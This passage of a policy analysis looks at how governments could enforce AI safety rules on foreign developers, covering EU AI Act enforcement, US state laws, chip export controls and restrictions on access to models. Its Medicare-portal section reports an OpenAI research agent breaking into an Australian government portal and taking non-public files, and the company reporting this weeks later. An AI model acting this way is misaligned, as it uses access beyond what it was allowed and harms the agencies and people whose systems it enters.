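The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, within a month of gaining them. It sent two sets of requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first concerned safety, security and independent evaluation. The Commission has not named its recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August,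 but Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. No fine, restriction or recall under the model rules had become public by early December.

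Four months is too short to call this a failure, particularly as the law requires a hearing before any fine. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. So far the Commission has shown that it can question foreign companies that do business in Europe. Nobody yet knows whether it would take a popular American model off the market, especially after President Trump threatened the EU over a fine on Google under a different law.

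### California and New York

The two American state laws reach foreign developers in a similar way, but with much smaller penalties. California's SB 53 applies its computation threshold wherever the training took place. Its heaviest duties are for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The running rule does not cover internal use. Fines under SB 53 are capped at $1 million per violation.

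New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, expressly covered frontier models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, so either training a model in New York or offering one there would trigger the law. The version agreed with the governor allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. Such a developer would obey the state laws mainly to protect its reputation and its relations with the state.

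### When a developer changes its product everywhere

A law that reaches foreign developers may also change what they sell in other countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, examines the conditions under which EU rules would do this. The EU market must be large enough that leaving it would hurt the company, and customers must keep buying even if the rules make the product somewhat more expensive or worse. The EU's rules must also be stricter than other countries' rules, and its regulators must be competent. Finally, a separate version for other countries must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere. This is most likely when a rule affects an early stage of development, because the company would then have to maintain two sets of technology in parallel.

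In August 2022, two years before the EU AI Act entered into force, "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" tentatively predicted that parts of the Act would spread abroad through both companies' products and other countries' laws. The paper considered China more likely than the United States to copy the Act.

The prediction about laws has mostly not come true. In 2025 CEPA, a Washington policy institute, found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and both had stalled in the legislature. Peru had passed two laws modelled on the EU's but had little capacity to enforce them. Norway was adopting the Act itself, but Norway belongs to the EU's single market. Switzerland chose narrower changes to existing laws, and Britain, Japan and Singapore preferred lighter approaches. South Korea's law used the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but required no outside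 audit and capped fines at about €21,000. CEPA thought that a serious accident could still make the Act an attractive template.

The prediction about products is harder to judge. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice, but that Meta did not and Elon Musk's X accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signing does not show that a company changed the model it sells in Brazil or Japan. The prediction was made with the most confidence about high-risk products, such as medical devices and some worker-management software, but the EU has postponed the rules for those products, which leaves much of the prediction untested.

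The delayed and withheld releases in Europe are evidence against the prediction, but weaker evidence than they seem. Apple blamed the EU's competition rules when it held back AI features in 2024, and Meta's dispute with European regulators that year was mostly about using personal data for training. Both cases came before the AI Act's duties on models applied. They show that large companies will keep a product out of Europe for months over a legal dispute, which the simplest version of the Brussels effect would not predict, but not that companies would do the same over a safety test.

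In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum (2025) doubts the prediction for a different reason. He argues that privacy law dealt with a familiar harm, whereas nobody yet knows which AI rules work, so governments are more likely to watch one another and borrow selectively. He assessed the Act in advance, as Siegmann and Anderljung had, but the record up to 2026 fits his account of lawmaking better than theirs.

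### Stay or leave: a calculation

A developer will comply with the running rule if the home market is worth more to it than the cost of complying. The following figures are invented. A developer has $20 billion in annual revenue worldwide and keeps 30% of it as profit. Testing costs it $50 million a year, and waiting for results costs it one month's profit in the country concerned. The table compares a country where the developer makes $3 billion in annual revenue with one where it makes $100 million.

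| Per year, in $ million | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the rule | 900 | 30 |
| Testing | −50 | −50 |
| One month's delay | −75 | −2.5 |
| Profit if it complies | 775 | −22.5 |
| Profit if it leaves | 0 | 0 |

The developer stays in the large market and leaves the small one. The break-even point is about $182 million of revenue in the country. Because the tests cost the same in a market of any size, smaller developers would also leave sooner. This fits the claim, made without data in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), that mid-sized companies respond to conflicting rules by limiting where they operate.

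Small countries can keep a developer from leaving by accepting one another's tests. Ten countries like the one in the right-hand column would together bring the developer $300 million in profit. Delay would cost it $25 million and a single round of testing $50 million, leaving $225 million, so it would stay in all ten.

The developer could also stay and ignore the rule, which would save it $125 million a year in the large market. If the fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million, breaking the rule is profitable only if the yearly chance of a fine is below about 21%. If the regulator imposed the fine, the developer would probably pay, because refusing would put $775 million of profit a year at risk. The small country could write the same fine into its law, but the developer would leave a market worth $30 million rather than pay $600 million. A fine is therefore credible only up to what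 the developer would lose by leaving, which is its assets in the country plus its future profits there.

The developer decides separately whether to sell the safer model in the rest of the world. Suppose the model fails its test, and selling the repaired version abroad would lose the developer 2% of its $5.1 billion foreign profit, or $102 million. If the repair is a filter for home users and running it separately costs $20 million, the developer keeps selling the original abroad. If the repair requires retraining the model and maintaining both versions would cost $150 million a year, the developer sells the repaired version everywhere.

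These calculations leave out many of a developer's reasons for staying in a market or leaving it. A developer might accept losses in a small market to keep a rival out, or leave a profitable one because its own government objects to the rule. The calculations also apply only if the developer has something to lose in the country.

### Developers with nothing in the country

A foreign laboratory might publish the weights of an untested model on a public website without having an office, bank account or paying customer in the country. A broadly written duty on anyone who offers a model in the country may cover the laboratory, since users there can download the model, and a regulator could fine it for a breach. But courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so the laboratory could ignore the fine as long as it and its managers stayed out of the country.

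The EU's powers have the same weakness. The Commission can request a recall, but the penalty for refusing is another fine. A cap set as a percentage of turnover is zero for a laboratory that gives its models away and has no turnover, and the alternative maximum of €15 million is no easier to collect.

A law can still reach the companies between a foreign developer and its users. Cloud providers, hosting sites, app stores and firms that build products on the model often have assets in the country. The law could forbid them to supply an untested frontier model commercially once the regulator has listed it. That would remove the model from most ordinary products, but it would also place a real burden on companies that had no part in making it. It would not stop people from using private copies or foreign attackers from using the model.

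### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how little a country can compel a foreign developer to do, even when the developer is a large company with a reputation to protect. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence that it had reached personal information, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*.

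Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was assigned to research medical spending, and it entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, but did not write to the agency responsible until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it.

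Only a harm trigger clearly covers this case. The running rule would not have applied because OpenAI had not released the agent, and an output trigger would not have applied because nobody in Australia was using the results. The EU's Act might not have applied either, because it exempts development work before a model reaches the market, though a regulator could argue that an agent acting on live government websites was being tested in real-world conditions.

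In October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who had travelled from the United States. He said the company should have told those affected much sooner and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An Australian committee can summon people who are in Australia, but it has no practical way to make an executive come from California. Parliament could get almost 100 pages of its own government's emails and texts, but it depended largely on what OpenAI chose to disclose about events inside the company.

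OpenAI had good reasons to cooperate because it had Australian customers to keep and more than 100 organisations worldwide to notify of similar incidents. The government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting of AI-related cyber incidents compulsory. OpenAI said it would welcome compulsory reporting. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

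The case suggests that the duty could cover every developer that offers any AI product in Australia, and require a report whenever one of its models causes harm there, including a model it has never released. The government could then penalise the company through its Australian business, even though the incident had nothing to do with that business. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

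The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days that passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. To shorten that delay, the law would also have to require developers to monitor what their agents do on other people's computers. A developer with no Australian customers could ignore both duties, and Australia would then have to detect the intrusion itself.

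## Export controls on chips and rented computing power

A developer that can ignore a country's fines still needs chips, and in late 2026 most of the best ones were American designs made in Taiwan. The United States uses its position in the chip industry to restrict companies its courts cannot reach. Few other governments could do this alone, because few have an industry that every chip maker depends on.

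The stated purpose of the American controls is to keep computing power away from foreign military and intelligence work, and they do not enforce a safety test. But a government could use much the same legal mechanisms to withhold chips from developers that refuse the running rule's tests.

### How a chip control works

The US rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. For example, a Taiwanese manufacturer that wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H200 chip to a data centre in Malaysia has to work through several questions before shipping them.

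The first is classification. The US control list classifies advanced AI chips as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100, the H200's predecessor, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, the figure the National Law Review (2026) lists for both chips.

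The seller then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exports to some destinations need a licence whoever the buyer is. A licence may also be needed because of the end user, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, or the end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the chips. The end-user and end-use rules depend on what the seller knows, and "knowledge" in these regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable.

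If a sale needs a licence and no exception applies, the seller applies to BIS. BIS's review policy often matters more than the licence requirement. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS presumes that it will refuse most applications for China and other D:5 countries, reviews applications to sell certain lower-performance chips to China case by case, and presumes that it will approve sales to several other groups of countries.

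American law covers the servers in this example, even if they never enter the United States, through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the regulations apply to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Advanced chip factories outside China generally depend on American tools and design software, so the rule covers nearly all of their leading AI chips. It would not cover a chip that a Chinese factory made entirely with Chinese tools, and the United States would have no technology left to withhold from that factory.

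### From the first controls to the H200

BIS introduced broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment on 7 October 2022. The controls also restricted help from US citizens and companies anywhere in the world, even where no American product was involved (Mondaq, *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023).

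The original limit covered only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with the same processing power but slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added one for performance density, to prevent buyers from getting around the limit by combining many smaller chips. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the update also extended licensing requirements to dozens of other countries and applied the foreign direct product rule to Chinese companies' subsidiaries worldwide.

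The Biden administration then tried to ration chips globally. Under its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, 18 allies could buy without limit and embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Every other country received a default allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 49,900 H100s. A single buyer could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

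In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its controls on China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review, which made H200 sales possible. Exporters had to check their customers, submit the chips for independent testing and ship no more than half the volume to China that they shipped to US customers. China's government discouraged its companies from buying H200s.

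By then many exporters were unsure which older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed a licence since November 2023 and still did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy an H100 for its Malaysian subsidiary, but apparently not to rent one in another company's Malaysian data centre.

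Much of the chip purchasing that the US stopped had leaked into renting computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top-ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast transcript from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google.

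### The November 2026 rule

An interim final rule to stop this came into force on 19 November 2026. Such a rule binds companies while the government is still collecting comments on it. BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which BIS has to administer.

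The main provision, a new section 744.24, requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the seller knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the covered chips in a group. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. No general licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

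BIS also counts access across "linked data centres" towards the limit, so an operator cannot stay under it by dividing the chips between such sites. Linked data centres are connected physically or digitally so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest.

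The words "to or for" extend the control beyond the data centre's own customers. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the control covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. A Singaporean start-up that rents 2,000 chips to build a model for a client in Shanghai therefore creates the same licensing problem as if the client rented the chips itself.

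The obligation also continues after the sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the limit, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved, and the centre's owner or operator needs a licence. Sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about this requirement. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply if someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

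Sellers cannot avoid the control by asking no questions, because they have to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. BIS can also notify an individual company that particular sales need a licence (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

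A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and applying by that date is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "significant volume". The rule also leaves unclear whether an operator must add together the access of separate restricted customers. A large data centre could reach the limit with ten small Chinese clients if it must, while one Chinese group could try to stay under the limit by renting through ten subsidiaries if it need not.

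An exception covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products or content to users. The system must do nothing else, and it cannot generate text, images, audio, video or software, or contain a model that does. The supplier must report the restricted company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out. TikTok's video rankings would probably qualify, but a shopping assistant that writes its own product descriptions would not. BIS would find the difference hard to check from outside, because both run on the same chips.

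A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Advanced chips now need a licence to enter or change hands in these countries, even if no Chinese customer is involved. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion.

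The rule also covers Chinese-designed chips from foreign factories. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls, and BIS now gives them fewer ways to show otherwise. This most affects designers outside Taiwan and a group of allied countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

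### What 12,000,000 TPP is enough for

The limit allows a different number of chips for each model. These figures follow from the TPP values in the National Law Review:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |

One more H100 would bring the total to 12,000,656 TPP and trigger the licence requirement.

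Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their peak speed. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, 757 H100s working on 16-bit numbers would perform

757 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

At that rate, one allocation would take more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 43 such allocations at once, or about 32,500 H100s. With 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, one allocation would still take more than five years.

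A developer might try to rent 43 allocations from 43 operators. Chips that train one model must constantly exchange results, so the sites would have to work together and would probably count as linked. The restriction on frontier training is therefore fairly strict as written, but each operator sees only its own part of the arrangement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies this as the main weakness of customer checks, since a customer can divide its work between providers or jurisdictions.

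The limit leaves ample room to train models below the frontier. One allocation would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that its leading model at the time took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. At the same speed per chip, 757 H100s would finish that job in about 153 days. A model of that quality was far from the frontier by late 2026, but the same allocation will train a better model each year as computing needs fall.

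The limit also does little to stop a restricted company from using a finished model. As a rough illustration, a model might use 100 billion of its parameters for each word fragment it produces, at about two operations per parameter. At 10% of their peak speed, 757 H100s could produce about 375,000 fragments a second, enough to run 7,500 copies at once at 50 fragments a second each. The copies need not communicate, so a company could spread many more of them over unlinked data centres. For the running rule, a chip limit may therefore delay the training of an untested model but will hardly restrain an attacker who has already downloaded one.

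The new section does not cover data centres in the United States. A chip in Virginia has not left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the rule does not by its terms restrict a Chinese company that rents it. This gap is awkward in a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, though a legislator might defend it because American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor.

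The rule also selects developers by nationality. A Chinese company that passed every safety test would face the same limit as one that refused them all, while a Brazilian company that refused them would face no limit on its rented chips. To support the running rule, a government could instead license large allocations only if the customer agrees to test its models before release. BIS could attach this condition case by case. The condition would give foreign developers a reason to take the tests, unlike a limit based on where they have their headquarters.

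### Whether renting is an export

The data-centre rule has an uncertain legal basis. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that move from one place or person to another. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, only the results of a calculation. For this reason, BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

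BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over access through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA, but it had not become law when the rule appeared in November. WilmerHale sees BIS's support as a sign that the agency thought it lacked the power. An agency can ask for a clearer law without conceding that it needs one, but a company challenging the rule would cite BIS's support for the bill.

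BIS responds by regulating the chips rather than the rental. Selling a chip to a foreign data centre is plainly an export, and the government has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with them. The argument is strong for new sales but weaker for chips that a data centre lawfully imported years ago, because BIS must treat a new rental contract as a transfer of chips that stay in the same rack with the same owner. If a court rejected only the rule's application to those older chips, the rule would still restrict the supply of new ones, and its effect would grow as data centres replaced their old chips.

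BIS now reads the 2023 control on exports "for an entity" based in China to cover chips in a third country if a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing power. On this reading, some arrangements that companies thought lawful had broken the rules from the start, and BIS has invited those companies to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

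Another government could avoid this dispute by extending its export law to cover rented computing power before it needs to restrict such rentals. Changing the law can be slow. If the Senate does not pass the US bill before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed affair

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used indirect evidence such as press reports to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving, but the median equals about 185 allocations under the new limit.

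Prosecutors have dealt with much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors said the participants had falsified shipping papers and that money for the purchases came from China. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. The case shows that a small company could buy thousands of controlled chips before anyone stopped it, though one case is little evidence of how many smugglers get caught.

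Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, posed a harder problem for the authorities because it was large and dealt openly with Nvidia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that a Megaspeed associate helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia's AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. At the same assumed price, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. The reports do not establish how many, if any, went to China.

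The US government could not agree on whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to supply it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that his department, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had favoured the listing for months. The Commerce Department controlled the decision and had not listed the company. According to VOA, President Trump described the dispute as one between a friendlier approach and a willingness to risk confrontation.

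Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the November rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before. Whether or not he is right, officials had known about overseas rentals for several years before the rule came out. Export controls give the executive branch great discretion. It can close a gap without waiting for Congress, but it can also leave one open for diplomatic or commercial reasons. A country that relies on American chip controls to enforce its own safety rule would depend on such decisions.

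### Whether the controls have slowed China

Chinese developers have said that they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. Developers have some reason to blame shortages for their shortcomings, but Liang was speaking when his company was doing well, and the paper describes a specific technical effect.

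DeepSeek's engineers got a great deal out of the 2,048 chips they used to train V3, but these were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limit. V3's success therefore shows that a badly drawn limit failed. People often cite it as evidence that the controls themselves failed, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek would have achieved if the 2023 limit had applied from the beginning.

China's own production was small at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. He was defending a policy, but if his figure and the smuggling estimate are roughly right, illegal imports in 2024 were on the same scale as Huawei's output a year later. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, though each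 910C is less powerful than the best American chips.

Critics see that growth as the controls' main result. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Nvidia was losing those sales, so he had an interest in making this argument, but it does not depend on his motives. A Chinese developer has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips while it can still buy Nvidia's. When the controls prevent that, Huawei gains customers, money and engineers who find faults in its products.

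China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and its reluctance to accept H200s suggests that renewed American sales would not have ended that effort. The controls probably sped up China's switch to domestic chips while making computing power scarcer in the meantime. Restrictions on chip-making equipment limit how quickly Huawei can use its new customers' money to expand production. The available figures are not enough to separate these effects. They support the narrower conclusion that the controls made large training runs harder for Chinese developers through at least 2025 but did not prevent them from building strong models.

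For the running rule, such a delay is worth having only if developers abroad would otherwise train dangerous models without testing them. Chip controls restrict harmless models as much as dangerous ones of the same size. They also slow medical research and customer-service programs, which does the foreign country significant harm and gives it a strong incentive to get around the controls.

### Location checks

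Once a chip has left the factory, its maker usually does not know where it is. Ansari argues that export controls depend on governments being able to verify how chips are used after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop access to equivalent computing power through the cloud, but that the controls do not give governments any of these abilities.

A location check would help detect diversion. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 km round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip registered in Singapore that answered a server there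 within 10 milliseconds could not be in China.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. A government could make such checks a condition of a licence. That would be much simpler than requiring new circuits that count a chip's operations. Ansari estimates that those circuits would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

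The checks would need servers near every large data centre, especially in countries that border China, where distance alone is weak evidence of a chip's location. Smugglers might also extract a chip's key and use it to make another device in the permitted country respond in the chip's place. Inspectors would still have to visit when a chip stopped responding, because it may be broken, disconnected or smuggled into China. These faults are tolerable if the aim is to detect when thousands of chips disappear. A seller could refuse further deliveries to a buyer whose earlier chips had stopped responding, which would probably have exposed a scheme like Hsu's sooner.

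But a location check cannot identify who is using the chip. An H200 in Malaysia would pass every check while a developer in Beijing rented it. To find that developer, a regulator needs the data centre's customer and payment records and its logs of chip-hours, power use and network traffic. Providers already collect much of this data for billing, and Ansari judges that it could be used for monitoring now. Software can also recognise training runs from such data. Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten types of model, although researchers have not systematically tested the method against customers who try to disguise their work.

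## Denying foreign users access to hosted models

A company that runs a model on its own servers knows far more about its users than a chip maker knows about whoever ends up with its chips. It has their account details, payment records and requests, and it can cut off any of them within hours. In 2022, Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described how developers could use this control to give people access under certain conditions, which he called structured access.

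Under the running rule, structured access is an option between approval and a ban. A government could allow only vetted defenders to use a model that failed the cyber test, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It could also order domestic developers to keep dangerous capabilities from likely attackers abroad. Neither measure works on an open-weight model.

### Five ways to sort users

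| Basis of the denial | What the provider has to check | How the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, billing country, phone number | Users disguise where they are, or buy through a firm in a permitted country |
| Nationality | Identity papers for every user, including the employees of business customers | Providers rarely hold these papers, and software built on the model hides the person using it |
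| Ownership | Company registers, and the owners behind each shareholder | Owners divide their stakes, use nominees or control a firm by contract |
| Identity | Whether the applicant really is a particular approved person or organisation | People lend or steal accounts, and deserving applicants never get onto the list |
| Use | The content of each request, usually with automatic filters | Attack and defence look alike, and some users find wordings that get past the filter |

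Providers already have most of the data they need to check where users are and how they use a model. Nationality is the hardest to check, partly because a passport is not enough. US export law does not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, so a provider would also need immigration papers. Nationality is also a poor guide to which users are dangerous, since most foreigners are harmless and some criminals are citizens.

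Either the company or the government can choose the basis for denying access. A company can change its policy quickly and does not have to explain its decision to the people it refuses, but its refusal does not bind other companies, and a rival may sell them a similar service. A government order can cover every developer in the country and carry penalties, but it needs a basis in law.

### Denials that companies chose

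OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their models, and none of the lists includes mainland China. The restrictions depend mainly on a user's location, and many of the scientists Bao and colleagues studied got around OpenAI's restrictions. Users in excluded countries can also get access through a developer's partners. When OpenAI began blocking traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service for eligible customers in China would not change.

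Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025. The company refuses to serve any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates. Anthropic said it was concerned that the Chinese state could compel such firms to share data, and that the firms could use foreign subsidiaries to reach its models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

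A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company clearly fails this test, but a Singaporean start-up that belongs to its Chinese founders personally may pass. The test can also miss companies owned through a chain. Suppose a Beijing company owns 70% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 70% of a developer in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives 49%, just under the limit, although the Beijing company controls both. US sanctions rules avoid this result by applying the 50% test to each link in turn. A law that copies the ownership test should specify that method.

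Anthropic also restricted access to a model based on who the user was. In April 2026 it judged that Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was too dangerous for general sale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies and agencies so that they could fix their own systems first. On 2 June it announced that it would extend access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

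A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, and the public got Fable 5, the same model with strong safeguards. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept the two tiers in September, when it made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

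### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Business Standard. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers.

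The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. If 100 million people had used the models and half of them were foreign persons, a check that correctly identified 99% of the foreign users would still have let in 500,000, and the company could have faced a penalty for each.

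Many users would never have encountered such a check. Lawyers writing on Mondaq note that business software can send requests to a model automatically, through internal tools or autonomous agents. Anthropic would see an American company's account even if the person using the software were an employee in Toronto.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown is evidence against this, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the company stopped all use worldwide in under seven hours. The hard part was restoring access to only the right people.

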